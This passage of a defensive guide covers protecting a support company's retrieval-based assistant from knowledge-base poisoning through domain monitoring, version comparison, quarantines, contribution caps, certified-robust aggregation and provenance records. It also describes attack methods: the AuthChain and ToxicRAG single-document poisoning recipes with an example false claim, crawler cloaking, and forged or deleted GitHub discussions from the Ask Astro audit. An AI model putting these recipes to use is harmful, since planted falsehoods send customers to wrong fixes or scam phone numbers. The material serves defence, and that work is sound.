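
That low figure should not reassure the operator of a knowledge base. The training pipeline can be selective, and it discarded most pages with genuine comments too, whereas the support company wants to keep every page it has approved. The extraction figure is therefore the relevant one for the company. If a trade magazine adds a comment section after its approval, an extractor like that one will probably store the comments as if the magazine had written them. By contrast, adverts sold through automated exchanges didn't appear in the extracted text at all.

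### Why a hash can't decide

The right version of a file in a training dataset is the one the publisher saw, so a downloader can reject any file whose hash has changed. A company recrawls its sources to get new versions, so it can't reject every change. If the refund number on Acme's page changes, the page's hash changes too, but the company can't tell from the hash whether Acme or an intruder made the edit.

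Most changes are harmless. By April 2022, five months after LAION-400M came out, 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one modified image. Carlini and colleagues looked at a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most modified images, and found nothing that seemed malicious. If every change raised an alarm, the same rate would mean alarms for 29 of the support company's 40 domains within five months, and staff would soon stop checking the alarms.

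Website security has the same problem. Browsers can check the hash of a script that a page loads from another site, but *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a daily crawl in which only 3% of script addresses had unchanging content. The system it describes therefore checks each resource against rules, such as a rule that its domain must not be newly registered. An operator can likewise check pages against rules, using a hash only to find the ones that need a closer look.

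### Watching the domains

The company should record each domain's registration details on the day of approval and look them up again before every crawl. Registries publish these details through a lookup service called RDAP, and 40 lookups take about a minute. The company should keep the registration and expiry dates, the registrar, the name servers (the machines that answer DNS queries for the domain) and, for each approved host, the hosting service it points to.

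| What changed | Harmless explanation | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The registration date is later than the approval | The owner let the domain lapse and bought it back | Suspends the source and hides passages fetched since that date |
| The expiry date has passed | The owner forgot to renew | Stops fetching and tells the publisher |
| The name servers or registrar changed | The publisher switched suppliers | Holds new text until the publisher confirms the move |
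| The host points to a different hosting service | The publisher moved its website | Holds new text until the publisher confirms the move |
| The site shows only adverts or a "for sale" notice | None that would justify keeping it | Suspends the source |

The company has to get confirmation through contact details it already had, such as an account manager's telephone number, because an email to the domain or a form on its website would reach the new owner.

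A new registration date is the best evidence in the table. Registries for generic endings such as .com typically take about 80 days to release a name after a missed renewal, so a daily lookup gives plenty of warning. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues also found that lapses cluster around the anniversaries of registration, especially the first. The company can therefore review each source every year just after its domain is due for renewal, and check more closely the domains that were young when it approved them.

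A private sale doesn't reset the registration date, and privacy rules usually hide the owner's name. The lookups also fail for some countries' domains. For example, RDAP gives no registration dates for .de domains. In these cases, the company has to rely on the other rows of the table and on changes in the text. It can also ask its vendors to agree by contract to give notice of a sale.

Rechecks can be stricter when a source is easy to replace. *DomainHarvester* (2024), a method for building allowlists automatically, removes any domain whose name servers changed between two crawls or that ever used an expired certificate. This suits a list with thousands of candidates, but the support company has no substitute for Acme. Under the same rule, it would also have lost the trade magazine that renewed its certificate a day late.

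A suspension should last until a person approves the source again. A fixed waiting period looks simpler but can end before a malicious domain is detected. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026), 30% of about 1.16 million attack domains were detected within a week of registration, but the median was 60 days and one in ten took more than 403. A 60-day suspension would therefore have ended before about half of them were detected. An attacker who bought a domain because it was on an allowlist would also have good reason to wait until the suspension ended.

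### Comparing versions

Even with the same owner, a page may now contain something that nobody at the company has read. The pipeline should compare versions after each fetch, in this order:

1. Extract the text and hash that, not the HTML, which often changes with every visit because of adverts and timestamps. If the hash is the same as last time, stop.
2. Compare the new text with the old one passage by passage, and mark what is new, altered or gone.
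3. Send the page to a reviewer if a large part of it changed, say a third of its passages.
4. Send it to a reviewer whatever the size of the change if it touches a telephone number, a link, an email address, payment details or a command that customers might type.
5. Store everything else, subject to any quarantine.

The fourth step matters more than the third because a harmful change can be too small to exceed a size threshold. Attacks in the Cornell experiments succeeded by adding about 13 words, and a false refund number takes up one line. The threshold mainly detects when a new owner replaces the whole site or a publisher redesigns it.

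Suppose the company's crawler makes 10,000 fetches a day and finds 300 changed pages. Eight have changed by more than a third, and another 12 contain a new number, link or command. At three minutes each, reviewing those 20 takes an hour, while reviewing all 300 would take 15 hours. The other 280 pages enter the knowledge base unread, and some could contain a false statement in ordinary prose. The company could lower that risk by having a language model read those changes, although no published test shows how well this works on reference pages.

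The reviewer should read the marked-up text that the pipeline extracted, because the displayed page may hide some of it. The reviewer also needs a second source for any telephone number, because a page that an intruder has altered will look normal.

If the pipeline compares only the last two crawls, someone could rewrite a whole page, a tenth at a time each week, without crossing the one-third threshold. The pipeline should therefore also keep the last version that a person approved and measure the total change since then.

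A site that forwards only crawlers to a poison feed will look normal in a reviewer's browser. To detect this, the company can fetch a few pages per site a second time, from another network and with an ordinary browser, and compare the results. So and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for scripts. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, so even two fetches by the same crawler would differ.

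Other sites trap crawlers in endless generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* compared a normal test site with one run by Iocaine, a tool that generates such pages. The crawl of the normal site finished after 395 requests. The Iocaine crawl still had more than 5,000 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. An operator can set a page limit for each source, slightly above its usual size, and have someone check the source when the crawler reaches that limit.

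The company should run all these rules for a few weeks without letting them block anything. The system built by So and colleagues includes such a report-only stage so that administrators can correct bad rules before they take effect. If this trial produces 200 alerts a day, the rules are too sensitive for the staff available.

### Randomising crawl times

A crawler that visits the forum every night at two o'clock gives a contributor the same advantage as Wikipedia's timetable. The remedy is to pick a random time for each page. If the crawler visits once every T hours at a random moment, and a false post stays up for R hours, the chance that the crawler stores it is

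R ÷ T

as long as R is smaller than T. English Wikipedia's editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so Carlini and colleagues calculate that copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them. A weekly crawl of the support forum at the same moderation speed would store only 1.5% of false posts, because 2.5 ÷ 168 = 0.015.

Both the start of the crawl and the order of the pages have to be random. If the crawler visits the pages in the same order as before, anyone who notices it on one page can work out when it will reach the next.

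Random timing costs nothing in freshness on average, but it gives little protection against persistence. With a daily crawl and a 10.4% chance per attempt, someone who makes ten separate attempts gets at least one false post stored with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.104)¹⁰ = 0.67

A post that moderators never notice gets in whenever the crawler comes.

### How long to quarantine open-site text

When a quarantine ends, the pipeline has to fetch the page again and release only the new passages that are still there. Without the second fetch, it would release the poisoned copy a day late. The second fetch should come at a random time so that a contributor can't restore the false text just before it. On a wiki, the edit history shows whether the text stayed up throughout.

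Editors on English Wikipedia made half of their reversals within five minutes of the edit, 68% within an hour and 90% within a day. Carlini and colleagues conclude that holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would cut the vandalism in it by a factor of five. But these percentages exclude false edits that nobody ever reversed, and no delay helps against those.

To choose a delay for its three open domains, the support company can work through an example with assumed numbers. The example has 100 false edits, each made just before a crawl, and moderators never notice 20 of them. The quick moderators in the table remove the other 80 at Wikipedia's speed, so 98% of those are gone after a week. The slow moderators remove 20% of the 80 within an hour, 60% within a day and 90% within a week.

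The delay also holds back good posts. If the forum produces two useful new fixes a week and each would answer four customers' questions a day, every day of delay leaves eight questions a week unanswered.

| Delay | False edits admitted, quick moderators | False edits admitted, slow moderators | Questions left unanswered each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 46 | 84 | Fewer than 1 |
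| 1 day | 28 | 52 | 8 |
| 7 days | 22 | 28 | 56 |

A one-hour delay has almost no downside and, with quick moderators, stops more than half of the false edits. To compare longer delays, the company also needs to know how much harm an admitted edit does. If there is one attempt a week, and each edit that gets in causes 20 wrong answers before someone removes it, extending the delay from an hour to a day prevents between 3.5 and 6.4 wrong answers a week and leaves about eight more questions unanswered. The longer delay is worthwhile if a wrong answer does a little over twice as much harm as no answer, which seems likely for most technical faults.

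Waiting a week instead of a day prevents only 1.3 more wrong answers if moderators are quick, or 4.8 if they are slow, and leaves 48 more questions unanswered. For the longer wait to be worthwhile, a wrong answer would have to be about 37 times as harmful as a missing one with quick moderators, or ten times with slow ones. A day therefore suits ordinary troubleshooting, while a week makes sense for a forum with few active moderators or for fixes that could do serious damage.

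The result depends heavily on how fast the moderators work, and the company can measure that without posting anything false. It can save a few hundred new posts, fetch the same pages after an hour, a day and a week, and count how many of the spam posts are gone. If most of the spam is still there after a week, a longer quarantine won't help, and the company should reconsider crawling that board.

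When a passage disappears from a page, the assistant should stop using it at once, because a moderator may have removed it to undo a false edit. A vandal could abuse this rule by deleting true passages, so Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting later corrections only from trusted moderators. If a site doesn't show who removed a passage, the assistant should still drop it, because losing a true passage for a few days is safer than keeping a false one.

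For the 37 single-publisher domains, a blanket delay would do more harm, because the assistant would keep giving out a refund number that Acme had already withdrawn. The company should instead hide the old number as soon as the page changes and have a reviewer call Acme the same day. Until then, the assistant can tell customers that the number is being checked.

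## Capping what each contributor can add

A contribution cap limits how many answers an attacker can change, even if the attacker has passed every other check. It works even when nobody spots the false text, whereas a quarantine lets through every false edit that moderators miss.

### Limits on submission, storage and retrieval

The support company can count a contributor's text when it arrives, while it is in the store and when the assistant uses it.

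| Cap | Example | What it limits | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Three posts per account per day | How fast poison builds up | More accounts or more time |
| Storage | 50 passages per account | How much builds up if nobody notices | More accounts |
| Retrieval | Two passages per domain in one answer | How much of the material behind one answer comes from the attacker | A question that few others have written about |

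Crawlers also have request limits, such as one page every ten seconds, which some software calls rate limits too. These reduce the load on a website's servers but don't protect against poisoning, because a slow crawler eventually stores the same posts as a fast one.

The company doesn't run the forum and can't stop anyone from posting there, so it applies the submission cap when the crawler collects the posts, using the account name that the forum supplies as separate data. The cap should count passages as well as posts. A 5,000-word post split into 100-word blocks becomes 50 passages, so an attacker could plant 50 false statements under a cap of one post a day. An edit to an old post should count as a new post. Otherwise someone with a long history on the forum could rewrite hundreds of old posts in an afternoon.

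### Token buckets and limits per crawl

A simple daily counter has two faults. An account with a cap of five can post five times just before midnight and five times just after, and a member who writes only at weekends loses the allowance for the other five days. A token bucket, a method that network engineers use to control traffic, deals with both. Each account has a bucket that holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens every midnight. The pipeline takes one token for each post it accepts, and when the bucket is empty, further posts wait. Over t days, an account can therefore add at most

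B + r × (t − 1)

posts. With a bucket of five and one new token a day, that makes 34 posts in 30 days. A member who writes up five fixes on a Sunday can get them all in at once.

New accounts should have a smaller bucket, perhaps one token a week until ten of the account's posts have each stayed up for a month. Surviving posts are a better test than account age alone, because an attacker can register accounts and leave them idle for months. It isn't a strong test, since a language model can write ten harmless posts in a minute, but the attacker still has to wait a month.

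The 37 single-publisher domains have no public accounts to count, so the company needs a limit on how much each domain can add per crawl. If the forum board usually yields 150 new passages a day and the limit is 300, the pipeline holds anything beyond that and alerts someone. The same rule would catch an intruder who uploads thousands of pages to a vendor's site. It would also hold back the manual for a new product, which might add 800 passages overnight, until a staff member reviews it and lifts the limit for that crawl. Each file needs a size limit as well, since a crawler that counts only addresses would treat a 2,000-page PDF as one page.

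### How much poison can build up

Suppose an attacker runs 20 accounts on the forum, the cap is five posts a day, and each false post lasts three days before someone removes it. The accounts add 100 documents a day. By the end of the third day the store holds 300 of them, and after that removals keep pace with additions. In general,

standing poison = accounts × daily cap × days until removal

and here 20 × 5 × 3 = 300. An attacker who needs five documents per question, the number in the main PoisonedRAG experiments, can cover 60 questions with them. One who needs a single document per question can cover 300. A cap of one post a day divides all three numbers by five, which leaves 60 documents, enough for 12 questions at five each or 60 at one each.

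A token bucket weakens this protection. If each of the 20 accounts has saved up five tokens, it can post five documents on the first day and one on each of the next two, so the store would briefly hold 140 planted documents instead of 60. The company has to account for this burst when it chooses the bucket's size.

Removing posts faster works as well as lowering the cap, since removing them after one day instead of three also divides the total by three. But posts that nobody notices stay in the store, so 20 unnoticed accounts each posting once a day would have 1,800 documents there after 90 days. A storage cap of 50 passages per account would limit them to 1,000, assuming one passage per post.

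A lower cap reduces poisoned answers by a smaller proportion than poisoned questions, because an attacker who can target only a few questions will choose the most common ones. Suppose the 12 most common questions in the forum's field make up 20% of what customers ask there, and the 60 most common make up 45%. The lower cap then cuts the number of targeted questions by four fifths, but the share of customers who ask one of them falls by only a little over half.

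### Attacks that need one document

Under a small contribution limit, attackers can target more questions if they need only one document for each. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) describes one such attack, called AuthChain. A language model first identifies the question's intent and the names and relationships it mentions, then writes a text that gives the wrong answer. A second model checks whether the text covers all of those names and relationships, and a third revises it if not, which took 1.3 rounds on average. Another step adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution.

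*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that presents the false answer as news. The attacker writes a document that acknowledges what people used to believe, invents events that overturned it and lists institutions that supposedly now agree. In the paper's example, the attacker writes that earlier cast lists credited Greg Wise as Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly catalogued studio contracts show Hugh Grant played him. The attacker then tests the document on a language model and revises it up to twice if the model doesn't give the false answer.

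| | AuthChain | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents per question | 1 | 1 |
| Genuine texts in the store | The datasets' full collections | 115–127, 200 and 9,139 passages |
| Models that answered | Six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | Four small ones, with 4 to 8 billion parameters |
| Success on Natural Questions | 77.8% on average | 86–91% |
| Success on HotpotQA | 87.0% on average | 74–80% |
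| Success on MS-MARCO | 81.5% on average | 61–63% |

The AuthChain figures are the stronger evidence because those tests used stores of millions of texts. They may overstate the attacker's success, though, since the researchers counted any output that contained the wrong answer as a success. The same experiments tested PoisonedRAG, an older method, with one document instead of five, and it still succeeded on an average of 45% to 60% of targeted questions, depending on the dataset.

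The ToxicRAG results need more caution. On Natural Questions, the store held little more than a hundred genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, and 47% of the retrieved passages were planted, some for other questions. Each result comes from a single run. In a separate experiment with the same model, retriever and number of passages, the success rate on Natural Questions was 71%, not 88%. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the strongest rival attack, which was at most 11 points in the main results, so it is uncertain which attack is most effective. Lu and colleagues did not test any defences.

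In tests by AuthChain's researchers, two systems that have the model weigh up its sources cut the attack's success rate to between 11% and 60%, depending on the model and dataset. Three rounds of related conversation before the question also reduced success with GPT-3.5, from 74–90% to 54–61%. Detectors that look for several documents supporting the same answer would probably miss both attacks. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that requires an influential phrase to recur in at least three or four of the five retrieved documents.

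A submission cap therefore limits how many questions an attacker can target, but it can't protect any particular question. Any cap above zero still lets the attacker post the one document that gives customers a false fix for licence errors. The ToxicRAG format would also look quite normal on a support forum, where members often report that a fix stopped working after an update.

### Fake accounts

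A cap per account limits what each person can add only if each account belongs to a different person. Someone who opens several accounts gets an allowance for each, which computer scientists call the Sybil problem. A cap can't solve this problem, but it does make each document take more effort to plant.

Suppose an account costs the attacker 50 cents and lasts three days. If the forum allows five posts a day, the attacker gets 15 documents from each account, at about 3 cents per document. A limit of one post a day reduces this to three documents, at about 17 cents each, so planting 60 documents takes 20 accounts and costs $10. If the forum also asks for a phone number and this raises the price of an account to $5, the same attack costs $100. That may put off a prankster, but it won't deter the scammers who plant false airline numbers, since one call to such a number led to a $4,500 charge.

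Requiring a confirmed email address does little to stop someone from opening many accounts, because anyone with a domain can create thousands of addresses. Requiring a phone number, a small payment or an invitation from an existing member does more, but it also keeps out honest people who value their privacy or know nobody on the forum. Only the forum can impose these requirements. It can also see which accounts share a network address or a device, while the support company sees only names, joining dates and posts.

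With that information, the company can still treat accounts as one contributor if they post nearly the same text, the same link or the same telephone number. It can also set a joint limit for all new accounts, such as ten posts a day in total, which stays the same however many accounts an attacker opens. But an attacker can use up that limit with rubbish and keep genuine newcomers out of the knowledge base.

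An attacker can get around most of this by buying or hacking established accounts. A cap per domain is stronger than a cap per account, because the company has approved only 40 domains and an attacker can't add another.

### At most two passages in ten

To apply a retrieval cap of two, the system goes down its ranked list and skips any passage from a domain that has already supplied two, until it has ten. The number of poisoned passages behind an answer can't exceed

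compromised domains × passages allowed per domain

so one compromised domain can supply at most 2 of the 10. This holds however many documents the attacker has planted and however highly they rank.

The calculation is only right if the domains are independent. One person with accounts on the forum, the question site and the wiki could fill six places under separate caps. The company should therefore give its three open domains a joint cap of two. It should also count copies toward the original source's cap. Otherwise, if three trade magazines reprint a hacked vendor's announcement, the same false text could take up eight places.

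With a cap of two passages per domain, filling ten places takes at least five domains with relevant passages. If only three domains have any, the assistant should work with six passages. Relaxing the cap to fill the other four places would give them to whoever has written the most, which may be the attacker.

The cap can also cut useful text. A procedure in Acme's manual may span four passages, and a customer who gets only the first two will be stuck halfway. The company can let each tier 1 vendor supply more passages on its own products, but a hacked vendor can then supply more too. For refund numbers, the assistant searches only tier 1, where often only one vendor has the answer, so the retrieval cap gives no protection.

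A limit of two poisoned passages doesn't make the answer safe, even where it applies. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten passages per question and planted instructions in one of them. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 31.2% when the altered passage ranked first and to 41% when it ranked last. False statements can also change answers when most of the documents are correct. *One Shot Dominance* tested questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, in stores where three quarters of the documents were correct. Plain false documents changed 9% of the answers on average across three GPT models, while false documents with an institution's endorsement changed 45%.

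### From a limit to a guarantee

In those experiments, the model read all the passages together, so a single one could affect how it treated the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG to prevent this. The system splits the retrieved passages into small groups, has the model answer from each group separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can spoil only its own group's answer, so there can't be more spoiled answers than poisoned passages.

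The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose a customer asks how to clear a licence error, and the attacker has two passages in the ten. Of the other eight, six support restarting the licence service, one supports reinstalling the program and one says nothing about the error. The attacker's two votes can bring reinstalling up to three, but restarting still wins with six. The result is certain whenever

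votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > number of poisoned passages

where only the genuine passages count as votes. With four genuine votes to two, the attacker could force a tie, and the guarantee is gone.

Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but two correct free-text answers can be worded differently, so RobustRAG also has a version that counts keywords. It takes the keywords from each answer, counts each one once per answer, drops the rare ones and has the model write a final answer from the rest. With a known limit on poisoned passages, a tester can work out which keywords will always be kept, which will always be dropped and which depend on the attacker. The tester then generates the final answer for every possible combination of keywords. If all of these answers are correct, nothing the attacker writes within that limit can make the final answer wrong.

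The share of questions that pass such a test is the certified accuracy. With one poisoned passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues certified 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions across two datasets. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 53% to 71% of the short-answer questions correctly, so it could guarantee only around half of its correct answers. Certified accuracy fell as the number of poisoned passages rose, and reached zero at five in ten. The support company's cap allows two poisoned passages, so it should expect lower certified accuracy than with one.

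A certificate also requires knowing the correct answer, so the company can measure certified accuracy on its 200 test questions but can't tell a customer that a particular live answer is guaranteed. In practice, RobustRAG protects more questions than it can certify. In tests with planted instructions and false statements, at most 15% of attacks succeeded against RobustRAG, compared with 37% to 100% against an ordinary system.

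Larger groups give the model more to work with but produce fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of three make four votes, and two poisoned passages could spoil half of them. Small groups are a problem for questions that need facts from several passages. Xiang and colleagues leave these questions to future work.

### What the successors guarantee

Shen and colleagues designed ReliabilityRAG to avoid losing information by reducing answers to keywords. It also has the model answer from each passage separately, but a second, smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model answers from their full text. If two sets are equally large, the system keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. The support company could rank passages by tier, so that in a tie the system would choose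 a vendor's manual over a forum post.

In the test with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, ReliabilityRAG scored 66% without an attack and between 59.6% and 65.4% with planted instructions in one passage. RobustRAG scored 60.4% without an attack and between 57.6% and 59.4% under attack. The gap was larger for short biographies, where ReliabilityRAG scored about 80 out of 100 and RobustRAG about 61. These results are for particular attacks, so a cleverer attacker might do better.

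ReliabilityRAG proves that, with high probability, no poisoned passage reaches the final prompt if at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned, which matches the company's two in ten. The proof assumes a large number of passages and a contradiction checker that seldom makes mistakes. With eight genuine passages, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of pairs of honest answers, and the requirement gets stricter as the number of passages grows. The checker is about 91% accurate on a standard test, but that doesn't show whether it meets this requirement, because the figure includes other kinds of mistake.

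*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids separate answers. It forms every possible set of, say, three retrieved passages and turns each set into a vector. It then looks for the set that lies closest to more than half of the others and gives the model a weighted average of that set's vectors. The method assumes that sets without poisoned passages will cluster together if they are in the majority.

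If two of ten passages are poisoned, whether most sets are clean depends on the size of the sets. Most pairs are clean (28 of 45), but most sets of three are not (only 56 of 120 are clean). The paper's main tests used sets of three from eight passages, with 20% of the passages poisoned. That works out to 1.6 passages, and most sets are clean if one passage is poisoned but not if two are.

When the condition holds, the proof limits how far an attacker can move the combined vector, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. The average limits under attack were loose, ranging from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (about 48 to 134 degrees), and two vectors at 90 degrees have nothing in common by this measure. In practice, attacks succeeded on at most 9% of questions, far fewer than such loose limits would suggest. Accuracy suffered on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several texts. With the model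 Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG answered 37% of them correctly under attack, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

| | RobustRAG (2024) | ReliabilityRAG (2025) | PRA-RAG (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | The answer to a test question is correct | No poisoned passage reaches the final prompt, with high probability | The combined vector moves no further than a set distance |
| Main assumption | Useful genuine passages outnumber poisoned ones by enough | At most a fifth poisoned, many passages, few checking errors | Most sets of passages contain no poison |
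| Certified accuracy, one poisoned passage in ten | 69–71% for multiple choice, 26–38% for short answers | The proof gives a probability, not an accuracy | The proof doesn't concern accuracy |
| Cost | 1.16 to 3.65 times the usual answering time | One model call per passage, and 45 comparisons for ten passages | About 6 seconds per question |

Tan and colleagues measured 26 to 27 seconds per question for RobustRAG, while Xiang and colleagues measured under two seconds for short answers on their own equipment. The company should therefore time any of these methods on its own system. For how-to questions that many sources cover, RobustRAG is the only one of the three whose guarantee concerns whether the answer is correct. ReliabilityRAG is the better choice for answers of several sentences, provided the company treats it as a defence that has been tested but not proven.

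### When only the attacker has written on the question

All three methods depend on honest passages outnumbering poisoned ones. The retrieval cap limits the attacker's passages but doesn't add honest ones. Suppose a customer asks about an obscure error code that only the attacker has written about. The system retrieves two planted passages and eight genuine ones about other error codes. RobustRAG tells the model to reply "I don't know" when a passage contains nothing relevant, and ignores those replies. The attacker then wins the vote because only the answers from the two planted passages are counted.

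Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and point out that even a person couldn't answer correctly from such passages. Retrieving more passages doesn't help either. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, most attacks on the standard Natural Questions dataset remained highly effective however many texts the system retrieved. In versions of the dataset with many more correct texts, retrieving more texts brought in more poisoned ones, but the attacks didn't succeed more often.

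The assistant can close this gap by requiring a minimum number of passages that agree before it answers. If one compromised source can supply at most two passages, the minimum can be three, from at least two independent domains, so an attacker with only one domain can't supply enough. The rule would also block true answers that appear in only one forum thread. Of the company's 200 test questions, the assistant answered ten correctly only by using the open domains, and it would no longer answer most of those.

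The rule can't apply to facts that only a vendor publishes. Nobody else can confirm Acme's refund number, so the company has to trust Acme and rely on the checks for changed numbers. Voting is most useful for how-to questions that several manuals, magazines and training firms answer. Before adopting it, the company should count how many of its test questions have correct answers on at least two independent domains. If only 30 of the 200 do, requiring a minimum level of support and otherwise returning "no approved answer" is simpler and does more good.

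### The cost to prolific contributors

On many forums, a few people write a large share of the useful answers, and a cap affects them most. Suppose the board gets 40 posts a day, with two experienced members writing eight each and 24 others writing one each. The table shows how many honest posts each cap would hold back, and how much poison 20 fake accounts could keep in the store if removal takes three days.

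| Daily cap | Honest posts held back each day | Standing poison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 40 | 300 documents |
| 3 | 10 of 40 | 180 documents |
| 1 | 14 of 40 | 60 documents |
| 1, but 8 for the two experienced members | 0 of 40 | 60 documents, or 108 if an attacker also takes over both members' accounts |

At a cap of one, all 14 of the delayed posts come from the two people who know the most. Queuing the posts doesn't help, because members who write eight a day and have one accepted will never catch up. The pipeline should therefore accept each member's most useful post, such as one that the person with the problem has marked as the solution. An attacker with two accounts can fake such a mark by asking a question with one and answering it with the other, but this doesn't increase the number of posts the attacker can add.

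Higher limits for named members are the better remedy. The company should choose these members by their record and review the list every three months, along with the source. Each exemption makes an account a more attractive target, because an attacker who took over both accounts could keep 48 documents in the store by posting eight a day from each. The pipeline should return a member to the ordinary cap if the account's activity suddenly changes, for instance if it posts links for the first time or resumes posting after months of silence.

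The company can test its caps before enforcing them by having the pipeline accept every post for a month and mark those the cap would have held. Someone then checks whether any marked post supplied a correct answer that no other source had. The forum in the earlier example produced only two useful new fixes a week, so a strict cap might delay hundreds of posts but hardly any fixes. If the marked posts include several fixes, the company should raise the limits of the contributors who posted them without changing the general cap.

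## Recording where each passage came from

Trust tiers and limits on what each account or domain can add both depend on knowing which account and domain each passage came from. Once the support company's crawler has split 40 websites into 100,000 passages, nothing in a passage reliably identifies its source. The pipeline therefore has to attach a provenance record when it fetches the page and keep that record with each passage until the assistant uses it.

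### The record, field by field

The table shows invented records for a passage from Acme's page on licence resets and for a forum post.

| Field | Acme's manual | Forum post | Where the pipeline gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested URL | `https://docs.acme.example/manual/reset` | `https://forum.example/licensing/5521` | The crawler's queue |
| Final URL | `https://docs.acme.example/manual/licence-reset` | `https://forum.example/licensing/5521` | The address after the last redirect |
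| Fetch time | 5 October 2026, 03:17:42 UTC | 5 October 2026, 19:40:08 UTC | The crawler's clock |
| Certificate result | Valid, usual authority | Valid, usual authority | The TLS check |
| Content hashes | Page `9f2c…`, passage `41ab…` | Page `c07e…`, passage `d815…` | Computed after text extraction |
| Author account | None | Member 48213 | The forum's data feed |
| Trust tier | 1 | 3 | The matching allowlist entry |
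| Parser version | Extractor 4.2, splitter 1.7 | Extractor 4.2, splitter 1.7 | The pipeline's own code |
| Approval reference | A-007 | A-039 | The matching allowlist entry |

The page hash shows which version of a page a passage came from, and the passage hash shows whether anyone has edited the stored text since. The pipeline should store the author's account number, because members can often change their display names. If someone finds a bug in the extractor, they can use the parser version to find the passages to process again.

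The recorded tier is the source's tier at the time of the fetch. If the company later moves a trade magazine from tier 2 to tier 3, the old records still show tier 2. The assistant should therefore use the approval reference to look up the current tier when it ranks passages.

At 500 bytes per record, 100,000 passages need only 50 megabytes of storage. Most of the work is making every step pass the record on. A splitter that cuts one post into 50 passages has to copy the record 50 times, and a step that joins texts from different authors makes the author field useless.

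Standards for describing whole datasets are too coarse to record where each passage came from. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists fields including a title, an identifier, an issuer, creation dates and licensing rules. The company could keep these once per source, in the approval entry, but they can't distinguish one forum member's posts from another's.

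### Why the pipeline must assign the fields

A web page can include an author's name, a publication date and a canonical link, which is a hidden tag that identifies the original address for search engines. Anyone who can edit the page's code can change all three. If an intruder on a training firm's site adds a canonical link to `docs.acme.example` and the pipeline stores that as the source, the intruder's text will get Acme's tier. Dates are just as easy to fake, and the AuthChain attack adds a recent one to its planted texts.

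*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a memory store for AI agents that sets each text's trust level by the channel it arrived on. A writer can ask for a lower level but never a higher one. A crawler can use the same rule. For the support company, the allowlist entry sets the highest tier a page can have. A vendor's page marked "community contribution" could drop to tier 3, but no wording on a forum page could raise it to tier 1.

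A text can also gain trust by passing through a trusted system. Karunanidhi cites a 2026 paper by Yedidel Louck, who calls this laundering and gives three routes: an agent's own summary, an echo through a trusted tool, and manufactured corroboration. Suppose the company has a language model summarise forum threads and publishes the summaries on its own website. The crawler then collects them as tier 1, including any false fix a forum member planted. Text that software derives from other passages should therefore inherit their lowest tier. A fix can move to a higher tier once a member of staff has tested it.

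### The Ask Astro audit

Trail of Bits' 2024 audit of Ask Astro shows what can go wrong when a pipeline keeps only part of this record. Ask Astro answers technical questions about Astronomer, a product for managing workflows in Apache Airflow. Its pipeline used HTTPS to download official and user-submitted text, including GitHub issues (public bug reports with comments), and stored the text in Weaviate, a database for embeddings.

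When a user asked a question, a language model reworded it twice, and Weaviate returned the stored texts most similar to any version of the question. A second service reordered them by relevance, a model removed the irrelevant ones, and another model call produced the answer. None of these steps used information about who had written a text.

The auditors reported four problems.

| Finding | Severity | Cause | Fix |
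|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted posts stay in the database | High | No check for deleted sources, and no facility for deleting documents | None reported |
| A commenter can hide or forge GitHub discussions | Low | A faulty text-cleaning rule, and authors' names stored as ordinary text | A change to Ask Astro's code |
| A crafted question can retrieve documents from another collection | Medium | Weaviate's Python library mishandled backslashes before quotation marks | A change to the library |
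| A crafted question can make the rewording step produce too much text | Low | The model could be talked out of writing just two rewordings | None reported, but Astronomer limits request rates in production |

In the most serious case, an attacker uses several fake accounts to post a whole discussion just before the pipeline runs, then deletes it. Forum moderators have little chance to see it, but the database keeps a copy. The attacker needs to know the schedule, which an open-source project may publish. Ecosyste.ms' *astronomer/ask-astro issues and pull requests* lists proposals to change ingestion from daily to weekly.

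Ask Astro already had some of the data it needed to find deleted posts. The code that Trail of Bits reproduces stored a link with every GitHub issue, so a scheduled job could have requested each link again and hidden the text if the page no longer existed. The code also had a field for a hash, but left it empty for issues. The auditors recommend deleting a text promptly once a moderator has removed its source. They also recommend that people review the database and log their actions in the provenance records.

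The second finding combines two bugs. The first was in a rule for removing boilerplate from GitHub issues. The rule deleted everything between an opening phrase and a closing phrase, but it matched the last closing phrase in the discussion, not the nearest. If the discussion already contained the boilerplate, a commenter could add the closing phrase again and erase every comment in between from the stored copy. A correct answer from Astronomer's staff would still be visible on GitHub, but the chatbot would never receive it.

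The second bug let a commenter forge a whole discussion. Ask Astro wrote each issue's author into the text after the label `BY:`, below similar labels for the title and date, so a comment that copied those labels looked like the start of a new issue. When the chatbot answered a question, it joined the retrieved texts with no reliable boundary between them, so the model couldn't distinguish the forged issue from a real one.

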